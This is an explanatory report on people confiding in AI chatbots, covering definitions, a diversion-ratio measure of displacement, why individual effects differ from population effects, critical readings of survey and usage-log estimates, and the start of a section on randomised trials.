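# How AI Chatbots as Confidants Could Change Human Relationships Across Whole Populations

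## What does it mean to confide in a chatbot, and why ask about whole populations?

Confiding in a chatbot means telling a conversational AI system about a private worry, a quarrel or a personal decision, and reading what it generates in reply. In an ordinary case, Ruth has argued with her sister over who should look after their mother. A few years ago she would have phoned her friend Tom that evening, but now she opens ChatGPT, types out what she and her sister said, and asks whether she was unfair. An hour later she has a draft apology and a plan for the weekend, and Tom never hears about the argument. Haupt (2026), in *TIME*, describes people consulting chatbots about apologies, passive-aggressive texts and how to end a relationship.

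People wanted to confide in computers before current chatbots existed. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that did little more than rephrase what users typed, and some users asked for time alone with it, as Smith, Bradbury and Karney recount in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025). Unlike ELIZA, which could not have said anything useful about Ruth's sister, current chatbots can keep up a long and specific conversation about her.

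A *confidant* is someone or something a person tells about private worries and important matters. A confidant need not be close to that person. In an interview with Oxford University Press (2017), the sociologist Mario Small said he had expected some people to confide in acquaintances but was surprised by how many do. A doctor or a colleague can be a confidant, and so can ChatGPT, even for a user who regards it as only software. Whether a chatbot could be a real friend is a separate question.

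Ruth used a *general-purpose assistant*, a chatbot built for many kinds of task that people also use for personal talk. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the standard examples and sets aside narrow systems such as customer-service bots. A *companion app*, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot built mainly for social or romantic talk. Replika's users can name their chatbot, design its avatar and choose whether it will be a friend or a partner.

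Users often ignore this distinction between products. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, describe people who use Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Some researchers therefore define a companion by what it does for the user. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call any AI system that provides companionship an "AI companion", whatever its designer intended. Under that definition, ChatGPT is a companion when someone uses it for companionship, so a count of "companion users" is very different from a count of people with Replika accounts.

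*Emotional support use* means turning to a chatbot to handle feelings, stress, loneliness or personal problems. Ruth's question to ChatGPT about whether she had been unfair qualifies because she asked it while still upset, but only asking it to fix the commas in her apology would not. Some cases are unclear, such as a question about a sister's legal duties from someone in tears. Surveys also word the category differently, so two surveys can produce different results without either being wrong.

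### What a chatbot offers, and what it lacks

First, a chatbot is easily available. Smith and colleagues point out that it does not sleep, has no job to go to and cannot get bored. The popular general-purpose assistants also all have free versions. Tom might be asleep, or might have heard about the sister before, and a therapist costs money and sees people by appointment. One user in the interview study *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) described therapy as "just an hour every other week" and said of the chatbot, "I can talk to it for hours."

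Patience is partly the same point, but it also has a social side. Someone who leans on a friend for an evening usually owes the friend something, even if only to listen next time. Smith and colleagues observe that a computer program creates no such obligation. People who worry about being a burden, or who think they overshare, can go over the same quarrel with it a fifth time without asking more of anyone they know.

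Memory used to be a weak spot for chatbots. Smith and colleagues listed it among their main limits as partners in 2025, but that judgement soon became outdated. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Free accounts got a lighter version that June, and users can switch the feature off. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a further update that would let new conversations start from shared context, beginning with paying American users. With these features, Ruth may not need to explain who her sister is when she returns in a month.

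Confiding in a chatbot also carries less risk of gossip. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed users of companion apps about privacy for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, and several felt safer with a chatbot because it is outside their social circle. Tom knows Ruth's sister, but the chatbot doesn't. One interviewee said of her Replika, "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody." Chiu and Foote borrow a distinction between *horizontal* privacy, which concerns what other individuals find out, and *vertical* privacy, which concerns what companies and governments find out. A chatbot offers good horizontal privacy but less vertical privacy than Tom, because a company runs it and can store everything Ruth types. Many of the interviewees knew this and coped by leaving out names and photographs, or by deciding not to care.

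A chatbot, however, has no needs of its own that Ruth could meet. When Tom's car breaks down or his father dies, Ruth helps him. Smith and colleagues argue that giving such help is one of the benefits of a close relationship, and a user cannot get this benefit from a program that needs nothing. Ruth also doesn't share a life with the chatbot. She can only talk with it, whereas friends and partners also eat together, raise children and pick each other up from the airport.

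Reciprocal disclosure is a harder case. When one person confides in another, the other tends to confide in return, and the exchange brings them closer. A chatbot can generate sentences that read like a confidence, and users may well respond to them as they would to a friend's. But the chatbot has no childhood or secret fear to reveal, and it risks nothing by producing the sentences. Smith and colleagues add that a chatbot's attention is unconditional, so users never experience being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise.

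These gaps are also a large part of the appeal. A confidant without needs is restful, which worries some researchers. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, ask whether people might socialise less if they can get some of the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining one. They present this as a hypothesis for research. An obvious alternative is that someone who has calmed down with the help of a chatbot may be better company the next day.

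### Displacement, complement and the diversion ratio

*Displacement* is time or disclosure that a person gives to a chatbot and would otherwise have given to another person. Chatbot use is a *complement* if it leaves human contact unchanged or increases it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, suggests two ways displacement might happen. The chatbot may take up attention that would otherwise go to a boyfriend. Expectations may also change more slowly, so that after long practice with a partner that accommodates everything, a person comes to feel that the compromises of a human relationship are not worth the effort.

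A measure from competition policy, the diversion ratio, can help quantify displacement. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* defines the diversion ratio between two products as the fraction of the first product's lost sales that would go to the second. If a café raises its prices and sells 100 fewer cups of coffee, and 30 of those sales go to the café next door, the ratio is 0.3.

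Economists have since applied the idea to time. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) paid randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to use the apps less, and tracked how they spent the freed time, including time away from the phone, with a monitoring app. Aridor did something similar by shutting off Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in the antitrust case where these ratios mattered, which is a reason to treat their estimates with care but little reason to doubt the definition.

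For chatbots the question runs the other way. The minutes have already arrived at the chatbot, and one wants to know where they came from. So the *diversion ratio* here is the share of chatbot time that would otherwise have been spent with people:

diversion ratio = (minutes with people without the chatbot − minutes with people with it) ÷ minutes with the chatbot

Suppose Ruth spends 60 minutes with ChatGPT, and without it she would have talked to Tom for 20. The ratio of lost conversation to chatbot time is 20 ÷ 60, or one third. The other 40 minutes would have gone to television, sleep, lying awake, or perhaps strangers on the internet. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* notes that people used to take relationship problems to anonymous forums such as Reddit. Time that Ruth moves from Reddit to a chatbot doesn't reduce her time with Tom.

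The ratio can also be negative, which means the chatbot is a complement. Suppose that on another evening Ruth would have phoned nobody, but after an hour with the chatbot she feels able to ring her sister and they talk for 15 minutes. Her human contact has gone up by 15 minutes, so the ratio is −15 ÷ 60, or minus one quarter.

A chatbot can displace a friend without resembling one. Goodman and colleagues build on Gary Becker's economic theory of time, in which any two time-consuming activities can compete, even if they serve quite different purposes. On their account, cooking dinner can be a substitute for Facebook. By the same logic, time spent with a chatbot might come mostly from time on other screens, if that is how a person was spending most of their free time.

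The measure is a share, so it has to be multiplied by the amount of use before it means much. One third of ten minutes a week is trivial, while one third of an hour every day is 140 minutes a week. It also counts minutes, not what people talk about. Ruth might phone Tom as often as before but talk about football, because she has already talked about her sister elsewhere. A researcher with only a time diary would miss that she now confides less in Tom.

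Finally, researchers can't observe the evening Ruth would have had without the chatbot. They have to estimate it from a comparison group or from what she says she would have done, and the estimate may depend on when they make it. If Ruth lost the chatbot in the first week, she might go straight back to Tom. After two years, she and Tom may have drifted apart, and she would then regain much less human contact by giving up the chatbot than she lost when she started using it.

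### Why individual effects do not settle population effects

An *individual effect* is the difference that chatbot use makes to the user when everyone else's behaviour stays the same. A *population effect* is the difference between a society where chatbot use is common and the same society without it. Multiplying the individual effect by the number of users to estimate the population effect works for some things, such as the electricity chatbots consume, but it does not work well for friendship.

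The simplest reason to study whole populations is that one person's chatbot use can affect people who did not choose it, an effect called a *spillover*. If Ruth talks to a chatbot instead of phoning Tom for 20 minutes, Tom loses the call too. Researchers who compared how much Ruth, a user, and Tom, a non-user, talk to other people would find no difference. That would suggest that chatbots do not affect human contact, even though both have lost 20 minutes of it. If the researchers left Tom out of the study, they would correctly measure Ruth's loss but miss his.

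Spillovers can also reduce the harm. Tom may have been the friend everybody phoned and be glad of a quiet evening, or he may spend the 20 minutes with someone lonelier than Ruth, so that another friendship gains. Even careful measurements of Ruth alone can't show the net effect.

Norms are a second reason to ask about whole populations. People learn what is normal to bring to a friend partly from what friends bring to them. If most of the people Tom knows stop phoning after quarrels, he may start to see such calls as an imposition and stop making them himself, even if he has never used a chatbot. Chatbots could also have the opposite effect, if practice at putting feelings into words made people readier to do it with each other. Either change depends on how many of the people around someone confide in chatbots, so a study that gives chatbots to a few hundred scattered strangers would not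 produce it.

Research on TikTok cited by Goodman and colleagues offers a parallel. People's valuation of alternative apps rose more under a ban for everyone than when they alone deactivated their accounts, probably because a person who leaves alone still has friends on TikTok, while a ban sends those friends elsewhere too. Individual and collective experiments therefore measure different effects, and the result of one is a poor guide to the result of the other.

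Finally, many people use the same model. When a thousand people take their quarrels to different friends, some get bad advice, but the mistakes vary. If they all consult one model with a slight bias towards, say, cutting off difficult relatives, that bias affects all the advice in the same way. It might be too small to notice in any single conversation and still matter in total. Ghosh and colleagues argue that switching brands may not help much, because the companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods.

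Knox and colleagues take the argument about networks furthest. They distinguish between harm to the user, harm to the user's human relationships, and harm to society. At the level of society, they describe "reduced human social influence," in which people with more of their ties to AI systems are influenced less by other people, both directly by friends and indirectly by friends of friends. They expect such effects to become visible only over long periods and at large scale. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative and offer it as a set of causal hypotheses for others to test. But if they are right about the scale, studies of individual users could produce reassuring results even as the society around those users changes.

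Three outcomes matter most for a population. The first is social ties, meaning how much time people spend with one another and how much they tell one another. The second is *help-seeking*, which means asking friends, family, professionals or services for help with a problem. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) lists as open questions whether frequent chatbot use displaces people's support networks and whether it delays their search for help. The third is trust in human institutions such as medicine, the courts, the press and government. All three are also relevant to gradual disempowerment, the argument that humans could lose influence over their society step by step as AI replaces their participation.

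The three can change in different directions. Ruth's quarrel was about her mother's care, and the chatbot might have told her to ring the local council's care service. If she did, Tom would still have lost his call, but she would have sought more help, and from an institution she might never have thought of. Or she might have accepted the chatbot's account of what the council owes her mother, and believed it over an official who told her something different.

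## How many people confide in chatbots, and how often?

How much conversations like Ruth's with ChatGPT matter for a whole population depends first on how many people have them. The best single figure comes from a US survey conducted on 17–23 February 2026. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults ever use AI chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. Many more use them to search for information (42%) or get medical advice (20%). Use for emotional support falls steeply with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30–49, 4% of those aged 50–64 and 2% of those 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

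Other surveys have found much higher rates. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* puts "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who are online. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed seven Western countries and found rates of use for emotional support from 20% in France to 59% in the United Kingdom. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a large Gallup survey of young people in 16 countries. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, conducted another large survey, of teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The highest figure, 70%, comes from a Korean poll of young job seekers by a recruitment company, which the journalist 김 (2026) reports in *"사람보다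 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, an article about people who confide in AI.

| Survey | Country and date | Sample | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US, February 2026 | Adults | Ever using AI chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% (20% of under-30s) |
| Elon University, *The Rise of AI Companions* | US, May 2026 | 4,031 adult internet users from YouGov's panel | Using AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, from entertainment to romantic chat | 27% |
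| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | Seven countries, November 2025 | 4,641 people from a Qualtrics panel | Having used AI chatbots for emotional support | UK 59%, Spain 49%, US 31%, Italy 29%, Germany 25%, Netherlands 21%, France 20% |
| Gallup, in Gault | 16 countries, published November 2026 | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22, online | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Digital Wellness Lab, Bickham and colleagues | US, Brazil and France, November–December 2025 | About 2,850 people aged 13–17 who had already used a chatbot | Often or almost always using chatbots to express feelings, or to socialise | US about 30%, Brazil 34%, France 13–14% |
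| Jinhaksa Catch, in 김 | South Korea, August 2026 | 1,110 Generation Z job seekers (commercial sample) | Ever having confided worries or private feelings to generative AI | 70% |

### Why American estimates run from 10% to over 50%

Much of the gap between Pew's 10% and Elon's 27% comes from which uses of AI each survey counted. YouGov, the polling firm that ran the Elon survey, questioned people who use a large language model such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least occasionally. It asked whether, in the past six months, they had used AI to amuse themselves, share thoughts and experiences, get advice on personal matters, have company when lonely, discuss their feelings, role-play situations or chat romantically. Anyone who said yes to at least one counted as an AI companion user, even someone who had only asked Gemini for a funny poem. Amusement was by far the most common answer, at 66% of the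 group. The announcement of the survey, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), nonetheless calls this group's emotional or social involvement with AI "significant".

The narrower items on the list come much closer to Pew's result. Of the companion users, who make up 27% of online adults, 38% had asked AI for advice on personal matters, which is about 10% of online adults. The same calculation gives about 9% for discussing their feelings and about 5% for seeking company when lonely. Pew's nearest figures are 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The two surveys therefore roughly agree on these uses, despite having different panels and questions. The share of online adults who use AI for anything on Elon's list beyond amusement must be between 10% and 27%.

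The same people can give different answers depending on how a question is worded. Among Elon's companion users, 32% reported using AI in the past six months to discuss their feelings or things on their mind, but 50% agreed with the statement that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. And 20% reported using it for companionship when lonely, while 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. The statements are a little broader than the list items, which explains some of the difference. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence bias.

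The American figures above 50% have a different denominator. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, but YouGov selected these users because they already used AI in some such way. Those who seek this advice are about 14% of all online adults. It is easy to lose track of the denominator when repeating survey results. 김, writing about the Elon survey for Korean readers, gives the correct 27% but also describes it as about one American adult in three.

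The time window can't explain why Elon's figure is much higher than Pew's. A longer window should include more people, since someone who confided once in 2024 and never again would answer yes to "have you ever" and no to "in the past six months". Elon asked only about the past six months and Pew set no limit, so the difference in windows should have made Elon's figure lower. The window probably does matter for the Korean poll, where confiding once is enough to put someone among the 70%.

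The remaining difference is how the panels were recruited. Pew normally recruits its American panel through random samples of home addresses, while YouGov and Qualtrics use people who have signed up to take surveys online. To correct for the obvious differences, YouGov matched and weighted its sample on sex, age, race, education, region, home ownership and the 2024 presidential vote. These corrections don't rule out that people who join online panels are keener on chatbots than others of the same age and education. The agreement on the narrower items suggests that this problem is modest for the Elon survey, but it may be severe for the seven-country study.

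### How far to trust the British 59%

Amat-Lefort and colleagues write that they used quotas to get an even spread across seven countries, with 200 people in each. That would total 1,400, but their sample has 4,641. The number of people who used chatbots for emotional support is nearly the same in every country, between 184 and 200, while the number who didn't ranges from 128 in the UK to 750 in France. It looks as though the panel company kept admitting people in each country until it had about 200 users, and the researchers then dropped a few who failed quality checks.

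A quota of this kind can still give a good estimate if people are sampled at random. Suppose an interviewer stops random passers-by until she has found 200 dog owners. If she has to stop 1,000 people, about a fifth of passers-by own dogs. If she stands outside a park where people walk their dogs, she will reach 200 much sooner and overestimate how common dog ownership is.

Something like this may have happened in Britain, because the British sample is unusually young. Of its 312 members, 140 (45%) were aged 25–34, compared with about one in six British adults, 12% of the French sample and 9% of the Dutch sample. People aged 25–34 were also the heaviest users in the study, and 117 of the 140 Britons in that group said they had used a chatbot for emotional support. If the British sample had the same mix of ages as the French one, and the rate within each age group stayed the same, the UK figure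 would fall from 59% to about 38%. This correction is rough, since the British sample included only eight people aged 18–24 and 26 aged 45–54. Still, the difference in age between the samples seems to explain about half of the gap between Britain and France.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of their samples varied between countries and that panel members may be more comfortable with technology than the general population. They also offer reasons for the British result, including stronger stigma around mental health care than in the United States and long waits for National Health Service treatment. Both are plausible, but the 59% figure overstates what they need to explain. Gallup's survey of 16 countries also makes a uniquely high British figure harder to believe. Gault reports that young people in the UK, the United States and Canada showed the least interest in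 AI, with only 20% using it at least once a day. However, Gallup surveyed younger people and asked about AI in general, so the two results could both be right.

The study's American results can be checked more directly, because Pew surveyed Americans three months later. In the seven-country sample, 128 of the 209 Americans aged 25–44 (61%) had used a chatbot for emotional support. In Pew's survey, no age group exceeded 20%. Some of the difference comes from Amat-Lefort and colleagues' broader definition, which told participants that emotional support included managing stress and personal reflection. They also asked about any past use, and 45% of users said they were partly experimenting out of curiosity. These factors seem unlikely to triple the figure on their own, and the panel probably accounts for much of the rest.

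Another reason to read the study's percentages as upper estimates is that some people may have answered yes to the question about emotional support when they mostly used ChatGPT for something else. The researchers invited users to paste in the last message they had sent to a chatbot for emotional support, and 731 did so. Only 267 of the messages (37%) were about wellbeing or relationships. Another 158 were about productivity and general knowledge, 93 were about physical health, and the remaining 213 included filler text and refusals. Some people, however, will have pasted something harmless to keep their real confidences private.

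The French, German and Dutch figures are less suspect than the British one because those samples include many older people. A fair reading is that around a fifth of adults who answer online surveys in these countries have tried confiding in a chatbot. The ranking of countries is poor evidence of differences in national character.

### Young people, and the world beyond Europe and North America

Gallup's 33% is the broadest figure for young people, but it measures companionship, which is narrower than advice. In the same survey, 68% had asked AI for advice. Gault doesn't say what the advice was about, and it presumably includes questions such as which laptop to buy. The share of 15- to 22-year-olds who confide in AI, in the sense used here, probably lies between the two figures. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar result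 from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Over a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. A ministry's survey deserves less weight than Gallup's, but the similar result makes Gallup's companionship figure slightly more credible.

Bickham and colleagues asked teenagers how often they used chatbots, which makes their survey more informative about habits. Around 30% of the American teenagers often or almost always used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings, and about as many did so to socialise. The figure for both uses was 34% in Brazil and 13–14% in France. Brazil stood out further for role-play, such as rehearsing a conversation, which 44% did frequently. These percentages cover only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, so the figures for all teenagers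 must be lower. Bickham and colleagues also cite OECD figures showing that close to 60% of Brazilian adults actively use AI, compared with only slightly more than 20% of French adults. If teenagers resemble adults in this, the gap between Brazil and France would be even wider among all teenagers.

The Korean poll is the least reliable guide in the table to a country's population. Jinhaksa Catch, which runs a recruitment service, polled job seekers of one generation, who may have more worries and more experience with AI than other Koreans. When asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% named a friend, 26% generative AI, 18% family, 13% a romantic partner and 4% a professional counsellor. So although 70% had confided in AI at some time, about three quarters would start with someone or something else. Still, more respondents chose AI first than chose family, which is striking for so new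 a habit and should be tested on a representative sample of Korean adults.

The largest gap is Africa, which none of the single-country figures in the table cover. Yet OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, relative to each region's starting level. The evidence on confiding comes mainly from rich Western countries, while much of the new use is elsewhere. The contrast between Brazil and France is a reason not to assume that the rest of the world will resemble Western Europe.

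### Who confides most

The surveys only partly support the common picture of people who confide in chatbots as young, short of friends and probably single.

The clearest pattern is that younger adults are more likely to confide in chatbots. In the seven-country study, 63% of participants aged 25–34 had used a chatbot for emotional support, against 26% of those aged 45–54 and 7% of those aged 65 and over. The levels are doubtful for the reasons above, but Pew's survey also shows use falling with age. In the Elon survey, the share of companion users is 36% at ages 18–29 and 38% at 30–49, then drops to 17% at 50–64. People in their thirties and forties therefore make up a large part of the users, and many of them have partners, children and colleagues.

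Sex matters less, though some surveys find higher use among men and boys. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women. In the Elon survey, 30% of men and 24% of women were companion users. Bickham and colleagues found a wider gap among American teenagers who use chatbots, with 35% of boys and 26% of girls frequently using them to express thoughts and feelings. They found almost no significant sex differences in Brazil or France.

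Using chatbots for emotional support is also more common among people who consider themselves better off, contrary to the common picture. Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder from worst off to best off in society. On the top three rungs, 45% had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 17% on the bottom three. The Elon figures show a smaller difference by education, from 25% of people with a high-school education or less to 32% of those with postgraduate degrees. As new technology often does, chatbots seem so far to have reached well-off people at least as often as poorer people, even though free ones could in principle serve mainly those who can't afford a therapist.

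In Amat-Lefort and colleagues' sample, married or partnered people were about as likely as single people to have used a chatbot for emotional support. The counts work out to 31% of married or partnered people and 32% of single people, compared with 15% of the divorced and 8% of the widowed. The low figures for the last two groups probably reflect age. The paper describes users as more likely than non-users to be married or partnered (64% against 57%), but single people also made up a slightly larger share of users than of non-users (29% against 24%), because so few users were divorced or widowed. Since single people tend to be younger, and younger people use chatbots more, partnered people may even be somewhat more likely to use them than single people of the same age.

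Religion may have little to do with who confides in a chatbot. In the combined sample, 31% of Christians and 24% of people with no religion were users, but the difference comes largely from the odd British sample, where the rates were 65% and 31%. The two rates were practically identical in France and Spain, and non-religious people were slightly more likely to be users in Italy and the Netherlands. The combined rate for Muslims was 52%, but this is based on only 161 people.

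The study's statistical models do link religious belief and having a partner with more favourable views of chatbots, even after adjusting for age and country. But the models cover only how users rate a chatbot's benefits and trustworthiness and how much they intend to use it, so they can't show who becomes a user. A married churchgoer who has tried ChatGPT for emotional support may well like it better than a single atheist who has tried it, without having been any more likely to try it.

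The Gallup survey comes closest to measuring isolation, though none of this evidence measures it directly. Gault reports that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, and that those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots, chatbot use makes them lonelier, or something else causes both. But 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% were all among the 33% who used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users (26 of the 33 percentage points) must have had such a friendship.

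So lonely people can be more likely to use a chatbot as a companion even though most people who do so have friends. When Elon's survey asked companion users whether they would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends and family, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI and 27% valued both about equally. Bickham and colleagues found that more than half of the teenagers who had asked AI for advice also asked a parent or a friend about the same topic. Ruth, who has both a chatbot and Tom, is typical. This matters for the question of displacement because a chatbot can only replace conversations with other people if its user has people to talk to.

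A minority of users do fit the common picture of isolated people who rely on AI. One person in the Elon survey said ill health had left them very isolated and that they relied on AI to meet social needs. A 13-year-old boy in Brazil told Bickham and colleagues that he asks AI for help because his parents work a lot and he has no friends.

### How often people do it

Most people who confide in chatbots seem to do so occasionally. In the seven-country study, 31.5% of users turned to a chatbot for emotional support every week, or about 9% of everyone surveyed. Among Elon's companion users, 36% used AI daily, but that figure includes use for any purpose, including work.

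People who use chatbots more often also tend to confide in them more. Bickham and colleagues found that 49% of American teenagers who used chatbots every day frequently shared personal thoughts and feelings with them, compared with 18% of those who used them less. Daily users were also more likely to say that talking to a chatbot was easier than talking to a real person (65% against 36%) and that they felt a need to consult one before making decisions (49% against 18%). Daily use might lead people to confide, or people with more to confide might use chatbots daily. Either way, confiding is concentrated among frequent users, and a modest group of heavy users may account for a large share of it.

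Most confiding in chatbots happens on general-purpose assistants. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 64% had used Gemini, and 8% had used Character.AI. ChatGPT was also the most common choice for emotional support in the seven-country study, at 80% of users. OpenAI's records of what people type are therefore a valuable second source.

### What the company logs contain

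In 2025 OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT conversations. It sampled about a million messages that logged-in adults sent between May 2024 and June 2025, according to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that only 1.9% of the messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional use of its chatbot Claude found a similar share, 2.9% of conversations. These figures are shares of messages or conversations, not of people, so they could be low even if many people confide in chatbots, as the surveys suggest.

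OpenAI's count comes from an automatic classifier that reads each sampled message in the context of its conversation and assigns it to a single category. In the examples OpenAI published with the classifier's instructions, messages from a user who feels worried, or whose wife is angry with him, count as relationships and personal reflection. So does a request for tenth wedding anniversary ideas, though that is hardly confiding. But a request for tips on reducing stress counts as health and self-care, an apology email to the boss counts as personal writing, and asking ChatGPT to be one's girlfriend counts as role-play.

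The classifier would split Ruth's evening across several categories. Her question about whether she had been unfair belongs to the 1.9%, but the draft apology to her sister would count as writing, and a follow-up about what help the council offers would count as a search for information. If she had phoned Tom instead, he would have heard all of it as one conversation about her sister. The narrow category therefore probably misses more confiding than it wrongly includes.

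OpenAI's sample also left out people under 18, such as the teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab survey, and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an affair has a good reason to refuse. Anthropic's 2.9% is not directly comparable because it is a share of conversations rather than messages. A forty-message conversation about a divorce counts once in Anthropic's figure but could count forty times in a sample like OpenAI's.

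OpenAI now regularly updates its figures in *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on individual accounts and excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex. The series is less useful for measuring confiding than the 2025 study was. The documentation for the first version of Signals groups relationships and personal reflection with greetings, small talk, games and role-play in a broader category called "self-expression", so growth in that category could reflect more game-playing rather than more confiding.

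A falling share would be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making and analysing images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after a new image tool came out in April 2026. Each extra message of this kind lowers the percentage of messages about feelings, even if nobody confides any less. If the total number of messages doubled while the personal share fell from 1.9% to 1.5%, the number of personal messages would still rise by more than half.

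### From messages to people

In mid-2025, only 1.9% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but that amounts to about 47 million messages a day from one chatbot. By August 2026, OpenAI was referring to more than a billion users.

The 47 million figure counts messages, while the surveys count people, and the share of messages that are personal doesn't tell us the share of users who confide. Suppose every user resembles Ruth in a quiet month, when she sends 100 messages about recipes, work and train times and two about her sister. Then about 2% of messages are personal, but all users confide. If instead one user in fifty writes only about private troubles, the other 49 never do, and everyone sends the same number of messages, 2% of messages are still personal, but only 2% of users confide. OpenAI's 1.9% is consistent with either case and with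 anything in between.

A simple formula narrows this down:

share of users who confide in a week = personal share of messages × messages per user per week ÷ personal messages per confiding user per week

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). At 2.5 billion messages a day, the average user sends roughly 22 messages a week. This is approximate because the two counts come from slightly different months. About 0.4 of those 22 messages (1.9%) are personal. If people who confide in a given week send four such messages each, about 10% of users confide that week. The share is 4% if they send ten each and 21% if they send two.

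The share of users who confide can be larger over a longer period, because people have bad weeks at different times. Suppose 10% of users confide in any given week, but each person who confides does so only one week in four. Then 40% of users confide at some point. If the same people confide every week, the share stays at 10%. Surveys of Americans found shares between 10% and 27%, which fall within this range, so the 1.9% share of messages is no reason to think that respondents made up their answers.

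OpenAI has published both the share of users and the share of messages for some much rarer subjects. Bauschard, in *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US*, quotes the company's estimate that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users, a ratio of seven. In the same October 2025 release, OpenAI put signs of suicidal planning or thoughts at 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users, a ratio of three, and signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT at 0.03% and 0.15%, a ratio of five. If similar ratios held for relationships and personal reflection, the 1.9% of messages on those subjects would come from between 6% and 13% of weekly users. The ratios need not hold exactly, but one would expect the share of users to exceed the share of messages when people use one product for many things.

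According to OpenAI's June 2026 figures, people who had been on ChatGPT for six months had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks, and they sent 50% more messages a day. A student who signs up for help with chemistry may by spring also be confiding in it about a flatmate, though most of her messages would still be about chemistry.

The logs suggest that the average user spends very little time confiding in the chatbot. If each of the 47 million daily personal messages took two minutes, including reading the reply, the average across 800 million weekly users would be about seven seconds per day. At five minutes a message, it would still be under 20 seconds. These estimates leave out other chatbots, confidences that OpenAI's classifier puts in other categories, and all growth since mid-2025, so the true average may be several times higher. It would still be small compared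 with the time most people spend with others. If confiding in chatbots had already greatly reduced human contact in 2025, the loss must have fallen on a minority of heavy users, or the chatbot must have replaced a few conversations that were short but important.

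## What happens to people assigned at random to talk with a chatbot?

Surveys can show who confides in chatbots, but not how chatbots affect them. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot. Folk and Dunn found evidence of this in a year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), in which people who felt less connected to others went on to use chatbots more.

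Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and a fifth of them confide in chatbots, compared with a tenth of everyone else. The town then has 40 lonely users and 80 other users, so a third of users are lonely, but only 18% of non-users are. Users would be almost twice as likely to be lonely as non-users, even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

Random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers recruit people, randomly choose who talks to a chatbot, and compare the groups afterwards. The groups then contain roughly equal numbers of people who are lonely, rich or about to get divorced, so a later difference too large to be luck probably comes from what the researchers assigned. However, this only works for comparing the randomly assigned groups. If some people in the chatbot group choose to use it for half an hour a day and others for two minutes, comparing them has the same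 flaw as a survey.

Most of these trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. If someone in the middle of a group became 0.4 SD lonelier, she would be lonelier than about 66% of the group instead of 50%. An increase of 0.1 SD would take her to about 54%. Several of the papers use the statistic *d*, which is in the same units.

### Relief after one conversation, no change after two weeks

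A single conversation with a friendly chatbot seems to make people feel less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reports a series of experiments with chatbots. In the last one, with a planned 400 people per group, those who had just talked to an AI companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 in the control group (*d* = 0.40). The researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand put the subject in people's minds.

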